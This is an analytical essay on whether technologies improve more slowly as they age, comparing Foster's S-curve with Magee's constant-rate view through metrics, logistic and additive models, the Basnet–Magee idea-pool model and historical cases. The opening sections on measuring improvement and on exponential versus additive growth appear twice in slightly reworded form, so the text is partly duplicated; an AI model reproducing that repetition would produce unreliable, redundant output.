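# Whether technological improvement rates decline as technologies age

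## What it means for an improvement rate to decline

A watt yields more light than it used to, and a chip holds more transistors, but researchers disagree about whether such improvement slows as a technology ages. Richard Foster, a management consultant who popularised the S-curve in the 1980s, held that performance rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off as the technology nears a physical limit. Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and his colleagues hold that each technology improves at its own roughly constant percentage rate for decades.

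Some of the disagreement about whether improvement rates decline is about facts, but much of it depends on which variables are plotted against each other, and it is easy to get either answer by accident.

### Measuring improvement

A performance metric measures how well a technology does its job. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, say it should include the factors that affect a purchase, and give watts per dollar for solar panels as their example. The metric is usually something buyers want divided by something they must give up, such as money, time, weight or space. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) uses energy per cubic metre for batteries and capacity per unit of cost for blast furnaces. Doubling a furnace's capacity raises its cost by only about 60%, which increases capacity per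 unit of cost by about a quarter. Performance gains in this literature therefore include economies of scale as well as clever engineering.

The metric also has to measure the same thing in every year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost histories for 66 technologies. They treat electricity as a favourable case because a kilowatt-hour is the same unit of energy every year, and television sets as an unfavourable one because the price per set doesn't reflect how much better the sets became.

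Given a metric Q, the standard model of steady improvement is

Q(t) = Q0·exp(kt)

where Q0 is performance at the start, t is time in years and k is the improvement rate. Taking logarithms gives ln Q = ln Q0 + kt, so on a logarithmic plot steady improvement is a straight line and k is its slope. A declining improvement rate is a line that bends downwards.

Over one year performance multiplies by exp(k), so annual growth is exp(k) − 1, which is larger than k. Published tables often don't distinguish the two. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) lists an improvement rate of 36.33% for microprocessors, measured in transistors per chip. That figure is k, and it corresponds to annual growth of about 44%, or a doubling every 1.9 years.

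The difference between a continuous rate, k, and ordinary annual growth is small for slow technologies but large for fast ones. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives 2.93% per year for electric motors, which as a continuous rate equals 2.97% ordinary growth. It gives 228.8% for its fastest technology, a kind of network management software. Performance multiplies almost tenfold each year if that number is k, as the paper's equation suggests, but a little more than triples if it is ordinary growth.

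Rates for falling costs are calculated the same way but are negative. Farmer and Lafond give transistors a rate of −0.50, which means the cost falls by 39% a year, not 50%.

### Exponential, additive and logistic improvement

Under exponential improvement, the percentage rate k stays constant, so the absolute gains grow every year. If improvement is additive, the absolute gain is the same every year, and the percentage rate falls as the total grows.

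US corn is a good example of the additive kind. Clancy reports in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* that yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre per year between 1980 and 2008, from about 100 bushels to about 150, while research effort stayed roughly constant. The growth rate therefore fell from 1.5% a year to 1.0%. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors would say that progress slowed, because the standard models of economic growth assume constant percentage growth. Their critics reply that the same research effort kept producing the same number of extra bushels. Both sides accept the data. The rate declined by the definition of k, but with no sign of a ceiling on yields or a shortage of ideas.

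Some evidence suggests that the productivity of whole economies grows along a straight line, as corn yields do. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found this pattern across many countries and periods in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence for the same pattern in the United States, even when the analysis started by giving the additive model low odds. However, I would not rely on this evidence for single technologies.

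## What it means for an improvement rate to decline

Researchers disagree about whether a technology's performance, such as the light a lamp produces per watt or the number of transistors on a chip, improves more slowly as the technology ages. Richard Foster, a management consultant who popularised the idea in the 1980s, held that performance follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as the technology nears a physical limit. Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and his colleagues hold that each technology improves at its own roughly constant percentage rate for decades.

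The disagreement over whether improvement rates decline is partly about facts. But much of it comes from differences in which variables people plot against each other, and it is easy to find a decline, or no decline, by accident.

### Measuring improvement

A performance metric measures how well a technology does its job. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, want it to include the factors that affect a purchase, and give watts per dollar for solar panels as their example. The metric is usually something buyers want divided by something they must give up, such as money, time, weight or space. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) uses energy per cubic metre for batteries and capacity per unit of cost for blast furnaces. Doubling a furnace's capacity raises its cost by only about 60%, which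 improves the metric by about a quarter. "Performance" in this literature therefore includes economies of scale as well as better engineering.

The metric also has to measure the same thing every year, which is difficult when a product's quality changes. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collected cost histories for 66 technologies. It treats electricity as a favourable case because a kilowatt-hour is the same product every year, and television sets as an unfavourable one because the price per set doesn't reflect how much better the sets became.

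Given a metric Q, the standard model of steady improvement is

Q(t) = Q0·exp(kt)

where Q0 is performance at the start, t is time in years and k is the improvement rate. Taking logarithms gives ln Q = ln Q0 + kt, so on a logarithmic plot steady improvement is a straight line and k is its slope. A declining improvement rate shows up as a line that bends downwards.

Performance multiplies by exp(k) over one year, so annual growth is exp(k) − 1, which is higher than k. Published tables often don't make clear which of the two they report. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017), for example, lists an improvement rate of 36.33% for microprocessors, measured in transistors per chip. That figure is k, and it corresponds to annual growth of about 44%, or a doubling every 1.9 years.

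*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) puts its fastest technology, a kind of network management software, at 228.8% per year. If that number is the exponential rate k, as the paper's equation suggests, performance multiplies almost tenfold each year. If it is ordinary annual growth, performance a little more than triples. The difference hardly matters for slow technologies. If the paper's 2.93% for electric motors is k, the annual growth is 2.97%.

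Rates for falling costs work the same way but are negative. Farmer and Lafond give transistors a rate of −0.50, which means their cost falls by 39% a year, not 50%.

### Exponential, additive and logistic improvement

Under exponential improvement, the rate k stays constant and the absolute gains grow every year. If improvement is additive, the absolute gain is the same each year, so the percentage rate falls as the total grows.

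US corn is an example of the additive kind. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reports that yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre per year between 1980 and 2008, from about 100 bushels to about 150, while research effort stayed roughly constant. The growth rate therefore fell from 1.5% a year to 1.0%. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors would say that progress slowed, because the standard models of economic growth assume constant percentage growth. Their critics accept the same data but reply that the same research effort kept producing the same number of extra bushels. By the definition of k the rate declined, but a constant annual gain is a smaller percentage of a larger yield, which is enough to explain the decline even if yields were not approaching a limit.

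Productivity in whole economies may grow along a straight line, as corn yields do. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found this pattern across countries and periods in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence of the same pattern in the United States, even when they initially assigned the additive model a low probability. Because an economy is a shifting mix of industries, these results don't establish whether individual technologies such as transistors or motors also improve along a straight line.

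The logistic curve is the commonest formula for an S-curve. It adds a ceiling, L, and its improvement rate is

r(1 − Q/L)

where r is the rate the technology would have if the ceiling were infinitely far away. Suppose that L is 100, r is 0.10 and performance starts at 1. The table sets this curve beside an exponential at 10% and an additive path that gains 0.1 every year, which also begins at 10%.

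| Performance | Exponential: rate | Exponential: years to reach | Additive: rate | Additive: years to reach | Logistic: rate | Logistic: years to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 10% | 0 | 9.9% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 23.0 | 1% | 90 | 9% | 24.0 |
| 50 | 10% | 39.1 | 0.2% | 490 | 5% | 46.0 |
| 90 | 10% | 45.0 | 0.1% | 890 | 1% | 67.9 |

The logistic takes 24.0 years to rise from 1 to 10, against 23.0 for the exponential. With real, noisy data, nobody could tell the two curves apart. The Roots of Progress blog essay *Exponential growth is the baseline* takes the view that every technology follows an S-curve and that only the first part looks exponential. In this example the first part lasts a quarter of a century, so a few decades of exponential-looking growth do not refute that view.

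The S-curve starts slowly only in absolute terms. The logistic gains about 0.1 in its first year, 0.9 a year when it reaches 10, 2.5 a year at the halfway point, and 0.9 a year again at 90. Its percentage growth rate is highest at the start. On a logarithmic plot, the bottom bend of the S disappears, leaving a line that starts out nearly straight and then flattens. This matters for reading Foster. Murray (2008), in *Technology Dynamics*, a lecture for MIT management students, describes the S-curve as "very, very slow in the beginning". If that means a low percentage rate, a logistic curve over time cannot produce it.

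Other S-curves slow at different points. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate trends and found that growth curves, the family that includes the logistic, remain popular. Another member is the Gompertz curve, whose improvement rate is proportional to ln(L/Q). With the same ceiling and the same 9.9% starting rate, the Gompertz rate has halved by the time performance reaches 10, while the logistic rate is still 9%. Finding no early slowdown is therefore stronger evidence against a Gompertz curve than against a logistic one.

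### What "age" means

The simplest measure of a technology's age is the number of years since it appeared. Foster instead plotted performance against accumulated effort, meaning the work people had put into improving the technology. Researchers measure effort by research spending, patents, revenue or cumulative production.

An improvement rate can decline when measured against research effort but not when measured against time. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, while the research effort behind each doubling grew nearly twentyfold, according to the work by Bloom and his co-authors that Clancy reviews. The rate of improvement per researcher therefore fell steeply, even though the rate per year did not decline.

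k can also decline while the improvement per doubling of cumulative production stays the same. If a product's cost falls by 20% with every doubling, and a doubling takes two years, k is about 0.11. Once the market fills up and a doubling takes ten years, k drops to about 0.02.

Age can also mean closeness to a ceiling. In the logistic formula, the improvement rate depends on Q/L and on nothing else that changes. With the same r, a century-old technology at 5% of its ceiling improves nearly five times as fast as a ten-year-old one at 80%. Applying the formula requires knowing the ceiling, L, and an analyst who infers L from a slowdown cannot then use L to explain that slowdown. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes the ceiling an explicit assumption. Growth in hardware and software efficiency diminishes near a maximum, and users can enter their own estimates of that maximum.

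### Performance and adoption

People often confuse Foster's S-curve with the S-curve of adoption. The share of households that own a refrigerator, for example, follows an S-curve over time because few people buy early, many buy in the middle, and eventually almost everyone has one. This curve has to flatten because a share cannot pass 100%, and its flattening does not imply that refrigerators have stopped getting better.

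Benson and Magee (2018) combine the two curves in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*. They propose that adoption takes off at about the time a new technology's exponentially rising performance catches up with that of the technology it replaces. They tested this idea on internet delivery of music and video, where the older technology was discs sent by post, and judged that both cases supported it.

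Woo and Magee tested whether improvement slows when adoption does, using 18 products from the automobile to the MRI scanner. For each product, they estimated k for the underlying technology twice, once up to the year when 10% of potential buyers owned the product and once up to the year when 50% did. The rate was lower over the longer period for ten products and higher for eight, which is about the split expected by chance. They conclude that adoption slows because markets saturate, not because improvement slows.

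This evidence is weaker than it looks. The longer period contains the shorter one, which pulls the two estimates together. The halfway point is also too early to look for saturation, because 14 of the 18 products in the study were spreading faster between 30% and 50% ownership than between 10% and 30%, so adoption of most of them had not yet slowed. Five of the ten declines come from a single technology, the electric motor, which Woo and Magee count once for each household appliance that uses it. They report, however, that removing such repeats did not change the result. These problems don't affect the distinction between the two curves, but the claim that performance improvement continues unaffected through saturation needs better support.

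### Metrics with a built-in ceiling

A bounded metric has a maximum that follows from its definition or from physics. Efficiency is bounded because no process can convert more than 100% of its input, whereas units per dollar has no such limit. If a bounded metric keeps improving, it must eventually level off.

The industrial chemical phthalic anhydride shows how much this can matter. Murray presents it as a textbook S-curve. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists spent some 100 man-years on raising the yield from naphthalene, the raw material, and it rose steadily. Between 1958 and 1972, they spent another 70 and got very little improvement. But yield is a percentage and was already high, so it had little room to rise. In Farmer and Lafond's data, which take their chemical series from a 1972 book, the cost of phthalic anhydride fell about 8% a year over an 18-year period that overlaps the stall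 in yield. Both records can be right because cost also reflects larger plants and cheaper ingredients, including a rival raw material, orthoxylene, that gives more product per pound.

Sometimes one can convert a bounded metric into an unbounded one without new data. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI models that carry out tasks in many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability 1 − ε, a model has even odds of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. An increase in the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% is an improvement of less than 1%, but it raises the task length a model can complete with even odds from about 69 steps to about 693. An analyst who plots only the success rate will report that progress has nearly stopped, even though the task length has grown tenfold.

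Fogelson and colleagues asked whether cheap AI models will catch up with expensive ones, but their warning that "the result may be imposed by the choice of performance metric" also applies to improvement rates. They think the right metric depends on what people value. For someone who wants a chess program that beats any human, performance has been good enough for years, and a phone can run such a program.

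Percentage changes in chess Elo ratings can also mislead, because the ratings are already logarithms of playing strength. Every 100-point gain multiplies the odds of winning against a fixed opponent by about 1.8. But going from 2000 to 2100 is a 5% rise and going from 3000 to 3100 is a 3.3% rise, so equal gains look like a slowdown when expressed as percentages.

So Foster's side has an advantage when the metric is a yield or an efficiency, and Magee's when it is output per dollar. Of the 11 technologies in the table by Woo and Magee, the tractor engine has perhaps the most obvious physical cap, since its metric is work done per gallon of fuel. It also improved the most slowly, with a k of 2.77% between 1920 and 1964. At that rate the work done per gallon triples every 40 years, which can't continue indefinitely because a gallon of fuel contains a limited amount of energy.

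## Why rates might fall and why they might hold steady

Long before Foster drew his curve, economists noticed that industries grow more slowly as they age. Simon Kuznets (1930), in *Secular movements in production and prices*, attributed this mainly to slowing technical progress. Arthur Burns (1934), in *Retardation in the Growth of Industries*, reported that Kuznets examined the technical histories of six industries (cotton, wool, iron and steel, boots and shoes, paper, and copper) and found progress slowing in all except copper. Burns doubted that copper was still an exception.

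Burns then fitted trends to 142 series of American output, covering 45 to 60 years from about 1870. In 122 of them, growth slowed faster than population growth did. Pig iron output, for example, was growing 8.5% a year in 1875 but only 5.9% in 1895. These figures measure an industry's output, so, like adoption curves, they are only indirect evidence about performance.

### Less left to improve

One of Burns's explanations does concern performance. He credits it to the German economist Julius Wolf, who argued in 1912 that every improvement leaves less to improve. Burns's example is the steam engine. Between 1769 and 1778, John Smeaton and James Watt cut the coal an engine burned per horsepower-hour from 30 pounds to 9, so later improvements could save at most another 9 pounds.

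That is true of absolute gains, but k measures proportional gains. By 1778, Smeaton and Watt had improved the engine 3.3-fold. An engine that turned all the heat in coal into work would burn about a fifth of a pound, a further 45-fold improvement. No real engine can reach that limit, but most of the distance to it on a logarithmic plot still remained. Having less left to improve implies a falling k only when a limit is close.

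Burns also describes a slowdown caused by poorer deposits rather than a lack of new ideas. American copper ore yielded 2.5% copper on average in 1906 and 1.41% in the 1920s, so miners had to process 71 tons of ore for a ton of metal, up from 40. Better technique more than made up for worse ore in most mining, but not in anthracite coal, where output per miner fell from about 1900. If the metric is cost, k can therefore drop while engineers are inventing as fast as ever.

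### Foster's ceiling

Foster (1986), in *Innovation*, made the limit central to the theory. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) explains his curve of performance against effort by what researchers are doing at each stage. At first they explore, and performance hardly improves because much of the money goes on experiments that fail. Once they know what works, they exploit it, and each dollar brings a large gain. Eventually they use up what their knowledge can yield, the technology reaches a limit set by physics or its own design, and the curve flattens. Foster drew such curves for products as different as tyre cord and artificial hearts.

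Because the horizontal axis is effort, the curve doesn't show when the slowdown will come. A company that spends twice as fast reaches the flat part in half the time. Growing effort can also hide diminishing returns, as it did with transistors. Suppose performance doubles each time cumulative effort quadruples. Each doubling then takes four times as much effort as the one before, but if cumulative effort quadruples every decade, performance still doubles every decade and k stays at 0.07. Rising effort can keep a time trend straight as long as more effort still improves performance, which it no longer does at a true ceiling.

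The theory can predict a slowdown only if someone can identify the ceiling in advance. Physics sometimes sets one, as it does for engine efficiency. But other limits come from a particular design and no longer apply once the design changes. For example, an engineer in 1935 could have correctly calculated a top speed for propeller aircraft that jets would later exceed.

A forecaster who misjudges the ceiling will also misjudge when improvement slows. In the logistic formula, raising the ceiling tenfold postpones the slowdown by ln(10)/r years, which is 23 years for a technology with an r of 0.10 and less than seven for one with an r of 0.35. If a technology improves slowly, a forecaster who underestimates its ceiling by a factor of ten could see no slowdown for two decades after the predicted date, even though one is coming.

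Gans and colleagues doubt that anyone can judge a technology's potential when it is new, and they cite many inventors who guessed badly. They also find it paradoxical that managers treat the S-curve as a fact about the technology, when the usual explanation for its shape is managers' own choices about when to stop exploring and start selling.

The main example compares two electric-car companies, Better Place and Tesla. Better Place used lithium-ion batteries roughly as they were and built stations that swapped drained batteries for charged ones. Tesla kept developing the batteries while it sold an expensive car to people who didn't mind the price. Better Place sold fewer than 1,500 cars and collapsed in 2013, while the cost of lithium-ion batteries fell 90% between 2010 and 2018. A curve based on Better Place's products would have levelled off far below what the technology could do.

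Gans and colleagues conclude that strategy, rather than physics, limits long-run performance, but two companies chosen with hindsight cannot support that conclusion. Their paper also includes a counterexample, in which Genentech beat the more exploratory Biogen to synthetic insulin by taking the scientifically less interesting route. Still, the car example is a good reason to doubt that one firm's plateau marks the limit of a technology.

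### Scale, complexity and used-up combinations

Other theories explain decline without assuming a known physical limit. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) collect several in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, where they argue that newer technologies should improve faster.

Devendra Sahal proposed in 1981 that technologies mature because they run into limits of scale or of system complexity. Limits of scale arise because an object's properties grow at different rates. Doubling every dimension of a column makes it eight times as heavy, but its cross-section, which carries the load, is only four times as large. A designer who keeps enlarging the structure must eventually use new materials or add supports. Added parts can then lead to the limit of complexity, because each one has to work with the existing parts, and a change to one is more likely to disrupt another.

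Lee Fleming's 2001 explanation for falling rates is that inventors run out of good combinations. If inventions recombine existing components, and inventors try the promising combinations first, later ones will tend to be worse. Sood and colleagues call this "recombinant exhaustion".

Improvement slows even if inventors try combinations of components in random order. Suppose the quality of each new combination is an independent draw from the same distribution. The chance that the nth draw is the best so far is 1/n, so the tenth attempt has a 10% chance of setting a record and the thousandth has a 0.1% chance. This result requires a fixed set of components but no ceiling on quality. Inventors can avoid this slowdown by finding a new component, which opens up combinations that nobody has tried, or by making many more attempts each year.

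### When money and people leave

A technology's improvement may also slow because people stop working on it. Burns thought that new industries drained old ones of capital and labour. When cotton mills opened in New Bedford, some of the town's wealthy citizens moved their money out of whaling because the mills were a safer investment. Whaling crews left for the California gold rush.

Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in invention. He compared patents with investment in railways, farming, paper making and oil refining. In railways, where he had the fullest data, share prices, investment and patents rose and fell together for a century. Smoothed over several years, share prices peaked in 1908, capital spending in 1911 and patents in 1912. He argued that a long decline followed because cars and trucks made other fields more profitable,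 so investors and inventors moved to those fields.

Schmookler considered whether a shortage of inventions depressed investment, rather than the reverse. An assistant listed about 250 important railway inventions, and Schmookler dated the waves of invention in it in the way most favourable to that idea. Even so, the inventions did not consistently come before the investment. He also gave a reason to expect investment to come first: an improvement that raises a firm's market share by a given percentage costs the same to invent whether the market is large or small, but it earns much less in a small one.

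This is good evidence that inventors follow demand, but weaker evidence about k. Patent counts measure inventive activity, but railways might have kept improving at the same rate with fewer patents. Benson and Magee compared technological domains and found no correlation between a domain's improvement rate and its number of patents.

If rates fall because firms withdraw research funding, the belief that a technology is mature can be self-fulfilling, since managers who expect a plateau may cause one by cutting the research budget. Sood and colleagues cite work by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis on this kind of abandonment. However, Burns also observed that firms in slowing industries often set up trade associations and spent more on research to win back their markets.

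Competition can also redirect effort without reducing it. Makers of cathode-ray monitors competed mainly on screen resolution until flat screens offered compactness. Sood and colleagues argue that such a challenge slows an old technology's improvement on its original metric, because its makers have to respond on the new one. k for resolution would then fall, but monitors as a whole might be improving as fast as before.

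These mechanisms differ in what would restart progress, and in how improvement per unit of effort behaves.

| Cause of the slowdown | Improvement per unit of effort | What would restart progress |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ceiling | Falls towards zero | Nothing, for that metric |
| Limit of scale or complexity | Falls | A different design |
| Exhausted combinations | Falls | A new component or principle |
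| Withdrawal of money and people | Need not fall | More money and people |

### How a constant rate could arise

In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Subarna Basnet and Magee propose a mechanism that could keep rates steady. In their model, performance grows exponentially because all technologies draw on a shared stock of ideas, and some technologies, such as chips, improve much faster than others, such as engines, because they can use those ideas more readily.

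The stock consists of "operating ideas", meaning ideas about how to make something work. For example, using a glass fibre to guide light is an operating idea that relies on the scientific fact that light reflects off the inside of a dense material at shallow angles. Telecommunications, fluorescence microscopy and fingerprinting all use this idea.

**Ideas combine.** Each year every idea in the pool has, on average, one chance to combine with another. A pool of 100 ideas therefore produces 50 attempts. If a quarter of them succeed, the pool gains 12.5 ideas and grows by 12.5%. The next year there are more ideas, so there are more attempts. With a success probability P, the pool grows exponentially at the rate

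K = ln(1 + P/2)

which is 0.118 when P is 0.25. At that rate the pool doubles every 5.9 years.

**A domain absorbs some of them.** Here the model borrows from work by James McNerney and colleagues on how costs fall. An idea changes one component of a machine, and that component affects d components, counting itself. The designers keep the change only if the machine as a whole gets better. If C is cost relative to its starting level and m is the number of ideas tried, then

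dC/dm = −B·C^(d+1)

where B is a constant. One factor of C is there because savings shrink as the cost does. The other factor, C^d, reflects the odds of success. The better the machine already is, the less likely a random change is to beat it, and the odds worsen faster when the change disturbs more components. Solving the equation shows that, once m is large, performance (the inverse of cost) grows as m^(1/d). If d is 1, doubling performance takes twice as many ideas. If d is 4, it takes sixteen times as many.

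Basnet and Magee apply this result to the number of ideas a domain successfully absorbs, which therefore grows at the rate K/d.

Engineers use absorbed ideas to make some feature of a product larger or smaller. When they change the feature's size by some factor, performance improves by that factor raised to a power, A. A blast furnace's capacity grows with its volume and its cost with its surface area, so capacity per unit of cost grows in proportion to its width, and A is 1. Shrinking the parts of a chip has a much larger effect. Halving their width doubles the speed and fits four times as many transistors into the same area, which gives eight times the computation, so A is 3, or closer to 4 if the parts also get thinner.

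Putting the steps together gives the improvement rate of a domain:

k = A·K/d

The table uses a chip with an A of 3 and an engine with an A of 1 as examples. The paper presenting the model gives no value of d for either, but suggests that d ranges from 1 to about 6. The table assumes a d of 1 for the chip, whose parts designers can change fairly independently, and 4 for the engine, where changing one part affects heat, weight and vibration elsewhere.

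| | Chip | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the idea pool, K | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Interaction, d (assumed) | 1 | 4 |
| Scaling exponent, A | 3 | 1 |
| Increase in absorbed ideas when the pool doubles | 100% | 19% |
| Improvement in performance when the pool doubles | 8-fold | 19% |
| Improvement rate, k | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Years for performance to double | about 2 | about 24 |

The results are close to the rates that Woo and Magee give for microprocessors and tractor engines, but this isn't evidence for the model, because other values of d would have given different results. K is also adjustable, since the 0.118 comes from a success probability chosen for the simulation. The example does show that modest differences in A and d can produce a twelvefold difference in k. With A between 1 and 4 and d between 1 and 6, the model allows k to vary 24-fold, slightly more than the 22-fold range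 that Magee and his colleagues had measured.

The formula doesn't include age, so if A, d and K are constants, a domain improves at the same rate in its tenth decade as in its first.

### What keeps the ideas coming

The first version of the simulation allowed inventors to reuse the same ideas without limit, so an idea made from a and b could combine with a again and count as new. Basnet and Magee thought this unrealistic, so they added a rule that no idea may use the same basic idea twice. A basic idea is one that first puts some natural effect to use. Under this rule, n basic ideas allow at most 2^n − 1 possible ideas, so ten basic ideas allow at most 1,023.

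Under this rule, the pool grows exponentially, then slows and stops, so the constant-rate model produces an S-curve when its supply of basic ideas is fixed. This is Fleming's exhaustion, and it can happen quickly. A pool that starts with ten basic ideas and grows at 0.118 a year would reach its cap in about 39 years.

In the full model, science prevents this slowdown. Ten scientific fields combine their knowledge, and each has a score for how much it can explain. A new basic idea arrives when the total score has grown by a factor R since the last one. Technology helps science in return by providing instruments, which limit how far science can advance.

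The simulations varied the initial number of basic ideas and the threshold R. These are the pool's growth rates in the nine combinations, compared with the formula's prediction of 0.118.

| Basic ideas at the start | R = 1.5 | R = 3 | R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.055 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.115 | 0.117 |
| 20 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 |

The two slow runs stalled repeatedly. Each time, the pool ran out of combinations, and progress resumed only when science supplied another basic idea. The run with ten ideas and an R of 5 went smoothly for a long time, then began to stall as well.

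Each new basic idea doubles the cap, and the pool doubles every 5.9 years, so the pool can keep growing at its full rate only if a new basic idea arrives about every six years. If new ideas arrive every twelve years, the cap grows half as fast as the pool would without it, and the pool must eventually hit the cap. A large initial stock of ideas only delays this. The runs that started with twenty ideas had more than a million combinations to work through, so their steady growth is weak evidence that slow arrivals are harmless.

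A line fitted on a logarithmic plot can have a high R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, even when growth includes long plateaus. R² was 0.943 even in the run with the longest plateaus, and a researcher who saw only that number would probably call the growth exponential.

### Where the constant rate could break

The main objection to the model is that it assumes much of what is in dispute. The simulation's rule for combining fields makes scientific knowledge grow roughly exponentially, and nobody has measured R. If basic ideas in real science arrive less often over time, the same equations produce a falling rate of improvement.

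The assumption of a shared pool of ideas matters just as much. Because the model makes every idea available to every domain, it rules out one domain running out of ideas while others have plenty, which is what Foster and Fleming think happens. For example, makers of blast furnaces may be short of useful ideas in the same decade that biology has plenty.

The number of attempts also has to keep growing with the pool. Over 40 years at the full rate, it increases about 110-fold. Suppose instead that inventors start with ten ideas and make just five attempts every year. They add 1.25 ideas a year, so the pool grows by 12.5% in the first year but by only 2% a year after 40 years, and k falls as this growth slows. Improvement is then additive, as with corn yields. Patents and research spending have grown roughly exponentially for decades, so the assumption that attempts keep growing fits the past.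 It would fail in a domain that inventors were leaving, as they left railways.

A and d may change with age too. Sahal's complexity amounts to a rising d, and if d goes from 2 to 4, k halves. As for A, one of the paper's own examples levels off. An engine's power grows with its volume and its heat loss with its surface, so its power per unit of volume is

a − b/s

where s is the engine's size and a and b are constants. However large the engine gets, this can never exceed a. When heat loss takes half of the gross power, the effective A is 1. When it takes a tenth, the effective A is only 0.11. The paper acknowledges that a fixed exponent is an approximation here, but the approximation removes the ceiling. Chips have a different limit, since no part of a transistor can be smaller than an atom.

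None of the evidence for the model directly addresses these objections. Basnet and Magee report that patent data support the claim that domains with more interaction improve more slowly. They also cite Farmer and Lafond, who found that fast-improving technologies have noisier rates, as the model predicts. Both results compare one domain with another. They help explain why chips improve faster than engines, but both could hold even if a domain's rate halved over its lifetime.

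In the cost equation above, each further idea brings a smaller percentage gain than the last, and Foster would agree that returns diminish. The rate stays constant only because the number of ideas grows fast enough to compensate. The two sides therefore disagree about whether that growth can continue, and whether improvement will reach a ceiling first.

### A chain of S-curves

Both patterns can occur in the same technology if a domain is a series of designs, each with its own ceiling. Suppose that every ten years engineers introduce a design with ten times the ceiling of the last one, and that each design follows a logistic curve with an r of 0.5. Suppose also that buyers always choose the best-performing design.

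When the new design overtakes the old one, the old design has reached 94% of its ceiling and is improving by only 3% a year, while the new one is at 9% of its own ceiling and improving by 45% a year. Ten years later the new design is also near its ceiling, and the next one overtakes it. Each design's progress follows an S-curve, but the best product on the market, measured once a decade, follows a straight line with a k of 0.23.

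Disk drives are the best-known candidate for such a chain, though Burns had the basic idea in 1934. He limited his claim that progress slows to periods when an industry's "basic technological framework" stays the same, and listed cases where it had changed, such as the rotary kiln in cement around 1890 and the Frasch process in sulphur around 1900. Progress generally slowed again after each change. He thought such changes were rare, so he still expected most old industries to slow down.

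The chain makes the two views compatible without settling which is right about the future. A domain's long-run rate in this picture is

k = ln(ratio of successive ceilings) / (years between designs)

If new designs start to arrive every twenty years instead of every ten, k falls from 0.23 to 0.115. It falls by about the same amount if each ceiling is only three times the last. A constant k therefore depends on a regular supply of better designs, just as the Basnet–Magee model depends on a regular supply of basic ideas. Each stalling run in their simulation is also a chain of S-curves, in which each new basic idea doubles the ceiling.

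The way researchers define a domain can also decide the answer in advance. Burns noted that if every change of framework counts as the birth of a new industry, the law of slowing progress becomes almost universally true. Conversely, if a domain is defined broadly enough, some new design will always keep its rate of improvement from falling. Magee's definition, one function and one body of knowledge, lies between these extremes but leaves room for judgement about when a new design draws on new knowledge, so researchers should set a domain's boundary before they look at its trend.

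### Data that would separate the theories

Most datasets record only the best performance in a domain each year, and a series of S-curves can look like a straight line in such data. A better dataset would track each design separately, even after a rival overtook it. If designs keep improving by a steady percentage until they are replaced, Foster is wrong even about single designs. If they flatten first, he is right about single designs, and whether the whole domain slows depends on whether replacements are arriving more slowly or raising the performance limit by less. Testing that requires data on several replacements per domain, which could mean a century of records for slow technologies.

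Testing whether a ceiling explains a slowdown requires an estimate of the performance limit, L, made before the slowdown. An engineer would calculate L from physics or from the design, record it, and later check whether the improvement rate fell in proportion to 1 − Q/L, where Q is current performance.

Annual figures for research effort are also necessary, because improvement can plateau either when effort is withdrawn or when the remaining possibilities are exhausted. Withdrawal is the more likely cause if spending falls before improvement slows. If spending holds steady or rises while improvement stalls, the cause is a technical limit or a shortage of ideas.

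The most informative cases would be domains that are close to a known ceiling, are still well funded, and have no successor design in sight. Foster's theory predicts that k will fall in those domains, while a forecaster who assumes a constant rate would expect k to stay the same.

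## Histories of single technologies

Schilling and Esmundo (2009), in *Technology S-curves in renewable energy alternatives*, describe Foster's S-curve of performance against effort as the usual pattern. But the economist Birgitte Andersen called the S-curve "still merely an image or metaphor", arguing that hardly anyone since the 1930s had followed individual technologies through long series of data. Long records do exist for about two dozen technologies. Some of these slowed down, some improved at a steady average rate for a century or more, and many stalled for decades and then started improving again.

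### Sailing ships and tyre cord

Foster's example from shipping is the *Thomas W. Lawson*, a seven-masted steel schooner that entered service in 1902, when steam was taking over. The ship was 475 feet long, and Watts (1979), in *The Thomas W. Lawson*, gives its intended cargo as 8,000 tons. But fully loaded it sat too deep for shallow ports, as Soundings' *A Mast for Every Day* explains, so it carried less and earned less than its backers had projected. This resembles one of Sahal's limits of scale, except that the limit was the depth of the harbours, which dredging could have increased.

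Speed was less of a problem for sailing ships. According to FreightWaves' *Maritime History Notes*, the *Lawson* regularly logged 14 to 16 knots up the East Coast with a cargo of oil, while the average steamship made 9. The comparison favours sail, because it sets an exceptional ship on a favourable route against ordinary steamers, and a tug first had to tow the schooner across the Gulf of Mexico. Still, it is hard to argue that sailing ships lost because they could not go fast enough. Steamers were also more dependable from early on, as Physics Today's *Clippers, yachts, and the false promise of the wave line* points out.

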